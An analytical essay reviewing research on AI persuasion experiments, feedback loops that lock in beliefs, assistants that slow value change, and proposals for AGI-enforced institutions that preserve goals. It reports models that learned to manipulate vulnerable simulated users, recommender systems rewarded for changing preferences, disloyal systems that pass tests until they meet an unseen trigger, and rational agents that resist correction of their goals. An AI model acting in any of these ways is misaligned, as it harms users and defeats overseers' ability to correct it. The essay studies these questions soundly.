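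So far, however, information about the listener has made language models only slightly more persuasive, if at all. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Some models received information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, and others were also trained on personal data. Personalisation increased the change in participants' agreement by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and never by more than one point. In the United States, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

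The models were most persuasive when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. The models that used the most facts also tended to be less accurate.

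This weakens the claim that control comes from understanding minds, since a system can apparently persuade people with very little information about them. But knowledge of how listeners respond in general did help. The same team used 56,283 conversations to train a second model that predicted how far each reply would change someone's opinion. Using this model to choose the best of at least twelve replies made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also made a small model, which many people could run themselves, as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

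AI systems can now also out-persuade skilled humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

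The advantage came from speed and volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching, in which they could chat with the AI, review their earlier conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Under these limits, the AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

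In the last experiment, an AI competed with professional fundraisers to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. So the effect can extend to what people do as well as what they say in surveys, although giving up part of a pound is a small sacrifice.

A 2025 study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that the conversations raised support for that candidate by about two or three points out of 100. Most of that change fades.

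| Conversations | Time until follow-up | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| AI on British political issues (2025) | One month | 36–42% |
| AI on election candidates (2025) | One month | About a third |
| AI on British policies (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14%: from 12.9 points to 1.9 |
| Human persuaders on the same policies (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 5%: from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero |

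The researchers did not preregister the 2026 follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the original experiments. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI that changes someone's opinion by two points after most of a year is more persuasive than a champion debater, but it doesn't have lasting control over that person.

A system that stayed in place would talk with each person more than once. If each conversation added ten points, 40% of any gain survived until the next month, and the effects added up, monthly conversations would level off at a gain of about 17 points just after each one and 7 just before the next. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If they do sustain it, a government might maintain opinions that it could not permanently change, but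 it would have to keep people talking to the system. The participants in these studies agreed to take part and received money, while people outside a study can ignore a chatbot.

People can also listen to someone else. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the change in opinion by 28%, and people who had read it wrote more and argued more. A rival can therefore make an AI less persuasive by giving people a reason to distrust it, even without offering a better argument. But a warning is a weak defence by itself, because most of the effect remained.

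A government with a monopoly on persuasive AI could prevent rivals from issuing such warnings. No experiment has tested persuasion under a monopoly, and its effects could be larger than the results here suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone can use the same systems, the companies that build them could decide which positions the systems can be used to argue for. But a monopoly depends on censorship and control of technology, which require no special understanding of the listener. It also faces Caplan's problem of freer states, because people who can hear foreign broadcasts or use a foreign chatbot have another source.

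It is also unclear how far any of this applies to loyalty to a regime. The experiments mostly concerned individual policies on which people could change their minds without losing friends or a job. People whose families have suffered under a regime may be much harder to persuade, while those who owe it their careers may already support it.

### Shaping the values of the next generation

Persuasion has to compete with opinions people already have. A society that could choose its children's values would avoid much of this difficulty. MacAskill argues that values have changed through history partly because new generations do not simply inherit their parents' views. He cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science progresses as older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works similarly, people who design their successors might stop it without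 meaning to. This could happen without a dictator if each generation gave its children, or its AI systems, the moral views it considered correct.

How much a designer must know depends on how specific the result has to be. Caplan's regime only selects for a general disposition. It could misjudge many individuals and still end up with a less sceptical ruling party, as long as its tests did better than chance and it kept using them. Giving a child a particular belief or preference, as MacAskill imagines, would require knowing how genes, brain development and upbringing combine to produce it. That is much harder, since people with similar temperaments can hold opposite opinions. A stubborn person, for example, may support the regime or oppose it.

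Selecting officials for docility could also fail to preserve the doctrine after a succession, because docile officials may obey a new leader who abandons it as readily as they obeyed the previous one. To keep the doctrine, the regime would need officials who obey the leader on everything except changes to the doctrine, and it could not find them by testing for general obedience.

A state would also have to wait around twenty years for a child conceived under such a programme to reach adulthood, and longer for the child to reach high office, before it could see whether the design had worked. Meanwhile, it would still need to keep existing adults loyal by other means. This delay is why there is no human evidence comparable to the persuasion experiments.

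AI systems would remove most of the wait, because their makers could test them and copy the ones they liked. A regime staffed by such systems would depend much less on understanding humans and more on whether their makers could give them the intended goals and keep those goals from changing.

### Letting people fix their own beliefs

People can already try to change their own beliefs and preferences by finding new friends, reading different news, meditating or taking drugs, but the results are limited and hard to predict. MacAskill thinks future people will be able to choose them much more precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, whose minds would run as software, because someone who understood the software well enough could edit it. Neuroscience might eventually advance enough to allow something similar for biological brains.

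Some people might use this ability to make a belief or preference permanent. In MacAskill's examples, a religious zealot chooses to be certain that a religion is true, so that no evidence can change his mind, and a political extremist proves his loyalty by choosing to permanently prefer his party. More moderate people might do the same under social pressure, for instance by making themselves permanently unable to tolerate views that their community condemns. A preference can also last because the person who has it wants to keep it. Someone who wants to obey a religious teacher, and wants to keep wanting this, has no reason to undo the change later.

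This would address Caplan's dilemma more directly than breeding would. A ruler could require candidates for high office to make their loyalty permanent, and could then send them abroad without worrying about what they saw. He would need a way to check that they had done it, since an ambitious candidate would have reason to pretend. The technique would require knowing in detail how a mind stores a belief and how to alter that belief without damaging the rest of the mind. Nobody can do this to a human brain today, and digital people do not exist, so the argument rests entirely on expectations about future technology.

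Even perfect certainty might not keep people's behaviour the same. Two believers who are equally certain that a scripture is true can disagree about what it requires, particularly on a question its authors never considered. An irrevocable preference for a political party doesn't determine which half to support when the party splits and both halves claim its name. To prevent such disagreements, people would have to agree on methods of interpretation and then lock those in along with their beliefs.

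Fixed beliefs also make it harder to correct mistakes. Leaders who are certain that their farming policy works will not abandon it after a famine, while a rival state could learn from the same failure and grow stronger. MacAskill worries most about people who modify themselves and then keep power for an extremely long time. Such people might eventually lose power to serious competitors because they cannot learn, but without competitors they could go on being wrong for much longer.

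## How systems that learn human values can also freeze them

People's beliefs could stop changing by accident if they learn from a system that has learned from them. Companies train language models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. People read the models' answers and adjust their opinions, and later models learn from those people. People can then mistake a model's agreement with an already common opinion for independent confirmation. This can happen even if the system has no special insight into human minds.

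*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift. It defines lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. Unlike global value lock-in, this has no minimum duration, so a belief could qualify and still disappear within a century.

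### Counting the same evidence twice

In their mathematical model, N agents estimate an unknown number. At each step, every agent takes a noisy measurement and updates a private average of its measurements. It also receives the beliefs and confidence levels of some other agents, and combines these with its private average as if they were new evidence.

The information a person gets from a chatbot often isn't new. Suppose a woman measures a river and tells a chatbot that it is ten metres deep. The chatbot learns from her and later tells her that it is about ten metres deep. She takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident, and the chatbot then learns from her greater confidence. Her one measurement has now counted twice, and it will count again in the next round.

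A "trust matrix", W, records how much the agents rely on one another. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that agent i puts on agent j's stated confidence. A weight of 0 means that i ignores j, 1 means that i takes j's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means that i counts only a tenth of it. Confidence here is precision, or one divided by the variance of a belief. It changes as follows:

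q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W q(t)

Here q lists every agent's confidence, and p lists the confidence that their own measurements justify. Each measurement adds the same amount to p, so p grows steadily. The behavior of the recycled part, W q, depends on the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Each pass through W eventually multiplies the recycled confidence by this factor.

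If the spectral radius is below 1, each echo is fainter than the last, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the echoes get louder. Confidence then grows exponentially and new measurements soon count for almost nothing, so the belief settles wherever the early measurement errors happened to leave it. The probability that this is exactly the right answer is zero. (As printed, the theorem refers to each agent's private average, which would reach the truth anyway with enough measurements. The proof concerns the combined belief.)

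To apply this to chatbots, Qiu and colleagues consider one AI and N − 1 people who talk to the AI but not to one another. With N = 101, the matrix looks like this, with a row for each listener and a column for each source:

| Listener | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | … | Person 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … | λ₁ |
| Person 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Person 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
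| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Person 100 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |

Suppose each of 100 people starts with one unit of confidence. The AI counts λ₁ units from each person, or 100λ₁ in total. Each person then counts a share λ₂ of the AI's confidence, so a round trip multiplies confidence by 100λ₁λ₂. Because a round trip takes two steps, the spectral radius is the square root of that number. If both weights are 0.1, the factor per round trip is 1, and any factor above 1 leads to lock-in. If both weights are 0.2, the factor is 4, and after ten round trips the original unit has become about a million, while each person has made only about twenty real measurements.

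Only the product of the two weights matters, so people could give the chatbot's stated confidence a weight of just 2% and still end up locked in if the chatbot gave theirs full weight. In numerical simulations, the group's belief converged toward the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1.

Having more users makes the threshold easier to reach only if the AI adds up their confidence. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of a single person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the loop would amplify beliefs only if people gave the AI's confidence more than full weight.

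The final belief may also be nearly right. With 100 people, it averages 100 sets of early measurements, and if their errors are independent, most of them cancel out. The theorem guarantees only that the final belief is wrong by some amount and held with far too much confidence. It also applies only to a quantity that has a true value. Whether moral values have one is disputed, so for them the model can at most describe how opinions converge.

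Whether the error is permanent depends on trust. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that changes slowly, provided it stays above the threshold. If trust fell below the threshold and stayed there, the recycled confidence would fade under the same equations, and new measurements would bring everyone back toward the truth. The theorem therefore shows permanent lock-in only for people whose trust in the system never falls much, however badly its answers turn out.

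### Simulated agents and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on a topic from Reddit's Change My View forum, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. In each round, every copy consulted an "authority" and then updated its own opinion. The authority used the same model and based its views on the group's opinions. The prompts described it as an expert and told each copy how much to trust it.

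On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged to about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The average opinion on it rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. But the agents had instructions to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which may be why they ended near the extremes. They also received no new evidence, so the simulation couldn't test whether evidence would have changed their minds. It showed that opinions became less diverse, but not how long the final opinion would last.

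The team looked for evidence from people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. After removing 97,809 conversations, most of which looked automated, they extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad categories near the trunk. Two concepts about baptism might share a small branch, while baptism and income tax might meet only near the trunk. The main measure of diversity runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The team applied it to the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

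Over the year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. A more informative test used three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced, the trend in diversity should turn downward at the switch. On the main measure, it did all three times. One of these results was fragile, because only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall. Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for factors such as language and date, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two.

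Other things could have changed on the same dates. For example, a new version may attract different questions because it is better at certain tasks. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence early-stage. They also had to assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT users in general, since OpenAI may not have trained its models on these conversations. People can also discuss a narrower range of topics without agreeing more. Someone who stops asking about religion and asks only about tax law may hold the same views on both as before. At most, a year of data from 2023 and 2024 suggests that the topics people discuss with chatbots became somewhat less diverse.

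Several forces counteract the loop. People check facts, and developers can improve models with methods that don't rely on human opinion, such as rewarding correct answers to math problems. Users also find new uses for chatbots, which may explain why diversity sometimes rose. Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces interact with the loop. In their model, fact-checking is a private measurement, which loses its effect once the echoes grow. In practice, a person who notices a chatbot's error may also trust it less, which would weaken the loop.

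### Assistants that hold people to their past values

A personal assistant learns mainly from one user. With N = 2, the loop above would amplify beliefs only if λ₁λ₂ exceeded 1, so at least one of them would have to take the other's confidence at more than face value. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes another way such an assistant could hold its user back.

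The paper's model tracks three things: a person's values, the assistant's record of those values, and the values that would best suit current conditions. Experience moves people toward the values that suit current conditions. The assistant pulls them toward its record, which follows them with a delay, so it pulls them toward their earlier selves. If conditions change at a constant rate, people end up a fixed number of steps behind:

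lag = (1 + a/m)/w

Here a is the strength of the assistant's pull, m is how fast its record catches up with the person, and w is how fast the person learns from experience.

So far, the person still changes as fast as the world does, only later. "Double stagnation" occurs when institutions also adjust to what people value. Lawmakers wait for public opinion, while assistants hold public opinion back. The whole society then changes at only a fraction of the pace that outside forces, such as new technology, would otherwise set:

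pace = 1/(1 + (k/w)(1 + a/m))

Here k is how quickly institutions respond to public opinion. The table uses the model's equations and default speeds, 0.1 for m and 0.05 for w, and assumes that k is also 0.05. The middle column gives the approximate time people take to close half of the remaining gap after a sudden change in conditions.

| Assistant's pull (a) | Lag behind steady change | Time to close half the gap after a shock | Pace of change with responsive institutions |
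|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 steps | 14 steps | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 32 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 89 steps | 14% |

Change never stops in any of these cases. Even before anyone uses an assistant, institutions that wait for people halve its pace. But the slowdown adds up, so after 1,000 steps, a society with a pull of 0.1 would have gone through 333 steps' worth of change instead of 500.

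In the paper's basic model, a strong pull slows a population's recovery from a shock but does not prevent it. The paper sometimes describes people as trapped, though it also proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die away in this model. In one simulation, a population with a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted after a large shock, while one with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly. People kept using their assistants because each assistant still agreed with its user, even though both were out of date. The strongly influenced population was still recovering slowly when the simulation ended, 120 steps after the shock, which is not much longer than the 89 steps in the table.

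The model comes closest to permanent lock-in when assistants also control what people learn about the world. If 90% of that information came through assistants, the lag in the middle row would rise from 40 steps to 490. At 100%, people's values would no longer respond to conditions. That would require them to learn nothing directly from their own jobs, illnesses or neighbours.

Developers can also give every assistant the same fixed principles. As long as the developers don't change them, these principles pull all users toward a common point, even users who never meet. This causes a lasting loss of diversity, though people still end up somewhere between the principles and what they learn from their circumstances.

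Highly connected people make the delays worse. In an ordinary random network, if 10% of people have assistants with outdated records, the population gets about 10% worse at following change. In a network where a few people, called hubs, have far more connections than everyone else, outdated hubs do much more damage because so many others adjust to them. This simulation starts with hubs that are already outdated, so it doesn't show how they became outdated. The same connections could spread new values quickly if the hubs changed their minds.

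The model remains purely theoretical, and its simulations involve no births or deaths, so they leave out the generational change that MacAskill emphasises.

### Systems rewarded for changing what people want

Some systems could have an incentive to hold people back. If developers reward a system for satisfying people's preferences, it may earn more reward by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a version of the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses a series of actions to collect rewards. In this version, the preferences of the person who judges the actions can change, and the agent's actions can cause the change.

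Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one +100. Over H steps, a system that always shows him conspiracy theories gets a total rating of 100(H − 2), while one that never does gets 0. A system that maximises the total rating will therefore change Bob if it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

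Developers could instead have the system keep optimising for Bob's initial preferences. This works well if he starts as a sceptic. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one. Even if he lost interest by chance, the system would draw him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later might not help, because by then he would sincerely ask for more of the same. However, he stays in this state only while the system keeps running and can influence him. The result also describes a perfect optimiser in a toy problem.

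Serving a person's initial preferences can also change him in a way that makes him miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he became one. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him writing.

Having the system plan over a shorter period would prevent some slow forms of influence, but it would also make the system miss harms that appear later. A system that considers only the next click would favor clickbait, while one that plans further ahead would account for users losing trust in its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The strictest allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according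 to every set of preferences the person could come to have, so in Bob's case it allows only doing nothing.

These examples show that an incentive exists, but a real system might not discover it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) later trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were vulnerable to it, even when these were a small minority, and behaved normally with the others. This makes it more plausible that the incentive is a practical problem, but an experiment with simulated users can't measure how long a real person's preferences would stay changed.

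### Following values as they change

In the Lock-in Hypothesis model, the most direct remedy would be to stop counting evidence twice. A developer could estimate how much a chatbot's earlier answers had shaped people's opinions and give those opinions less weight in training. This is difficult because nobody knows what those people would have thought without the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues suggest finding out through randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

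*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* proposes "adaptive alignment", in which an assistant's influence on a user weakens when the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions and returns once the user has caught up. In simulations, this lets people adapt much faster after a shock. The assistant must also update its record of the user's values faster during this period, or it will draw the user back toward their old values when its influence returns. But the method assumes that someone can measure which values suit current conditions. In practice, a developer would have to use a substitute measure, and whoever chose it would have considerable influence over what people came to value. Catching up may also be undesirable. The paper acknowledges that if society were abandoning human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them.

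Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test such methods in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of historical text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These models stand in for the people of their time. An AI system then moves through the centuries and faces three tests. In "Follow" it has to keep up with changing values, and in "Predict" it has to anticipate later ones. "Coevolve" adds the feedback loop by training the simulated humans on the AI's answers, then measures how closely the simulated humans' values resemble those of later centuries.

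Qiu and colleagues compared methods that realign the AI with each new century's values to methods that also project past trends forward. On Coevolve, the best method with projection scored 39.0 and the best without it scored 38.6, though the two used different underlying training techniques. On Predict, a method that realigned the AI each century without making predictions scored highest. The researchers call these results exploratory. Nearly all the documents are in English, and the team found that its historical models had limited ability to reflect changes in values.

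To stay neutral about what counts as progress, the benchmark's designers made no assumption about which direction of change is better. On Predict and Coevolve, an AI system therefore scores higher the closer it comes to whatever values came later. If people in one century had become crueller than their grandparents, a system would have scored higher for leading them to those crueller values sooner.

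## Whether a system could keep its goals unchanged for very long periods

The assistants and chatbots described above slow changes in people's values or narrow their range by accident, and they lose their influence if people stop relying on them. An institution that set out to preserve its values could be much more thorough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a plan in which it would store its values without loss, keep copies in many places, build AGI systems that pursue those values, and keep checking the systems for drift.

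They claim only that this is feasible, and they allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals its builders could not later change. They consider the storage step solid but are less certain that AGI systems would keep the intended goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

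Lasting even a million years would require a very low failure rate. If an institution has the same chance *r* of failing every year, its chance of surviving *N* years is (1 − *r*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*rN*). For an even chance of lasting a million years, *r* must be about 0.69 divided by a million, or roughly 7 in 10 million. No government has existed long enough to demonstrate a rate that low, so any argument that an institution could achieve it has to rest on how the institution would work. The rate could also fall over time. An institution that learned from its narrow escapes might start with a yearly risk of 0.1% and halve it every century, which would give it about an 82% chance of never failing.

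### Storing values without loss

A written constitution records only a small part of what its authors thought. Nobody can work out what the Bible's authors would have said about a moral problem that a new technology creates, because they left too little evidence of their thinking. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. If engineers could emulate a human brain in software, an institution could store emulations of its founders and consult them. Otherwise, it could store an AGI that had discussed a wide range of unusual cases with the founders and learned how they wanted to settle them.

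Digital error correction can protect such a file from random damage almost perfectly. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. If each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. The total work for a calculation of *w* steps grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as much duplication per step as one with a million.

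These methods assume that errors are independent. A meteor that destroys a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution also needs copies elsewhere. If it keeps copies at five distant sites, each site might have a 0.1% chance of destruction on any given day, with lost copies replaced within a day. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five on the same day is one in a quadrillion, which adds up to about 0.04% over a billion years. The serious threats are events that could strike every site together, such as a coordinated attack or a global catastrophe.

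Natural catastrophes of that size are rare. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of about a one in 10,000 chance that they will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. Aliens are harder to plan for, and the economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, expects even a power that dominated Earth to face competition from them in roughly a billion years.

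### An AGI-enforced constitution

Stored values have no effect until something acts on them. In MacAskill's example, a global hegemon, which could be a country, a company or an alliance, has an AGI enforce its constitution. The hegemon could let the AGI govern directly, or it could design every military and police system to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes and stop anyone from building disloyal systems.

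The system would store the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. MacAskill compares checking later AGIs against the original to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Lock-in might not require world domination. A single country could achieve it within its borders, and two rivals could bind themselves with a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. To do so, they would need to predict a neural network's behavior from its weights, which MacAskill thinks is possible in principle.

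The plan fails if nobody can give an AGI the intended goal, and this problem, known as the alignment problem, remains unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The AGI needn't be much more capable than a human or match its founders' values exactly. If its job is to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for example, it can misjudge unusual cases as long as it stops flagrant violations. A dominant institution could also use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's reasoning in great detail, because it could forbid rivals from using faster, unaligned systems.

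The institution has that last advantage only once it is dominant. If several powers were still racing, the one that paused to study its systems might lose. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by making the strong assumption that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution together. They also think that if alignment were not solved, AI systems with unintended goals would probably end up ruling the world in place of ordinary politics. Such systems might also last, even though nobody had chosen their values.

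Error correction would protect a slightly wrong goal just as well as the right one. If the original AGI had misunderstood the constitution, it would approve of any successor that misunderstood it in the same way.

### Checking for drift

Even a well-aligned AGI has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. An institution could protect goals stored as an explicit formula in a separate file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that an AGI's values might be too. Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and engineers later create software minds that can copy themselves overnight. The AGI must decide whether each copy is a person, and what the founders wrote may not settle the question.

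The institution's main remedy is to go back to the original. For an important decision, it could start up a fresh copy and teach it only what it needed to know to judge the case. Systems with routine jobs could return to a tested state every day. A system that needed long experience, such as a research engineer, could work under copies that had spent much less time on the subject and had to approve every new design. These supervisors might not know which design was best, but they could block one that looked catastrophic. (If AI systems are the kind of thing that can be wronged, resetting and testing them like this might itself be a moral catastrophe, a question that Finnveden and colleagues raise and set aside.)

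The institution could also put the same question to many copies, give each one the evidence in a different order, and go with the majority. Suppose that five copies each have a 10% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. If one such question came up each year and a wrong answer would end the arrangement, 23 copies would give it a better than even chance of lasting a million years.

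But copies of one mind may not err independently. If all five err because of the same flaw, voting leaves the error rate at 10%, no matter how many copies take part. A shared flaw that caused a fatal error on just one question in a million would by itself push the yearly risk above the 7 in 10 million that the institution can tolerate.

Such a flaw could lead a system to accept a bad argument. Imagine a civilisation committed to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds an apparently convincing argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument contains a mistake that every AI in the civilisation is prone to make. Fresh copies check the argument, agree with it, and rebuild the civilisation around minds that may feel nothing. The AIs still sincerely want to produce happiness, so they would pass a test of loyalty.

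One reply is to vary the AIs' designs as well as the order of the evidence. AIs with different designs might not share the flaw, although they might also interpret the goal differently. Another reply is to refuse to consider such arguments. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a very cautious institution could have weak AI systems recognise troublesome information and keep it away from other AI systems. When the institution couldn't settle a question safely, it could choose an inferior but not catastrophic option. It could also stop all philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological change so that no unfamiliar situations arose.

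But filtering out bad arguments requires recognising them without being persuaded by them, which the institution's AIs cannot reliably do. Banning every unfamiliar argument would avoid this problem but exclude good ones too. A ban would also be hard to combine with technological progress, since new technologies often raise philosophical questions that somebody has to answer.

Tests could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Finnveden and colleagues propose having supervisors watch a system whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and using tools that reveal its goals from its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent AGI. The loyalty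 tests depend heavily on this forecast, which is about a technology that doesn't yet exist.

### Drift in complex societies

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik doubts that future AI will have goals clearly defined enough to copy. AGI could resemble an ecosystem or an economy, in which many parts pursue their own aims and none contains the goals of the whole. A world government over such a society would change its values as the society's membership changed, even if it kept a perfect archive of its founding documents. Tomasik also sees why goal preservation might eventually prevail. Given enough time, a civilisation might manage to fix its goals and then keep them, just as a golf ball that rolls around for long enough may drop into a hole and stay there.

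Tomasik also thinks that digital minds could make values drift faster. Human cultures share some core values, presumably in part because human brains are similar and evolve slowly. A programmer, however, could radically change an AI's goals very quickly. He notes that a government could use the same power to edit rebellious impulses out of its citizens' code. Easy editing therefore favours whoever controls it, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the dominant institution has that control.

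Self-improvement poses a harder problem. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI should prove that each change it makes to itself is correct. Without proofs, he argues, each change carries its own risk, and the AI is certain to go wrong over a billion changes. By the formula above, it would need a failure rate below about 7 in 10 billion per change to have even odds of making them all without a failure. Tomasik suspects that there may be a trade-off between how much anyone can prove about a system and how much the system can learn.

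Finnveden and colleagues suggest a different solution, in which their institution could settle for AGI of roughly human ability and never improve it. If it wanted stronger systems, it could make each generation only slightly more capable than its testers and have several testers check every decision. Both methods are slow, and Tomasik points out that AGIs in a race with each other may be under pressure to improve quickly even if this makes their goals less stable.

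The values that govern a society can also change while every individual's values stay fixed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2014 that once machines share their owners' values, someone with 1% of the world's resources could keep 1%, on average, as the world grows. Tomasik replies that some people's investments will succeed while others' fail, and that wars and revolutions don't ruin people at random. Even if Christiano is right, a 1% chance of ending up with everything also averages 1%, so fixed individual goals would not settle the direction of a world with many competing powers.

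Tomasik leans toward thinking that goal preservation is hard, though he allows that clever solutions may exist. He also expects values to drift so much before any are preserved that the ones that last could seem almost completely alien to people today. His view and that of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could both be right, because most of his objections concern what is likely in a complicated and competitive world, whereas they ask what a single dominant power could do if it tried.

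### Whether rational agents protect their goals

An institution would need fewer checks if intelligent agents preserved their goals on their own. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that they would. In his example, an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would consider that future terrible by its present goals, so it has a strong reason to protect them.

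Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. They compared three kinds of agent that can all rewrite their own goals.

| Agent | Which goals it uses to judge the future | Whether it foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour | What it does |
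|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | It makes no difference | Rewrites its goals so that anything satisfies them |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | No | Has no preference either way, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Yes | Keeps its goals, and resists people who try to correct them |

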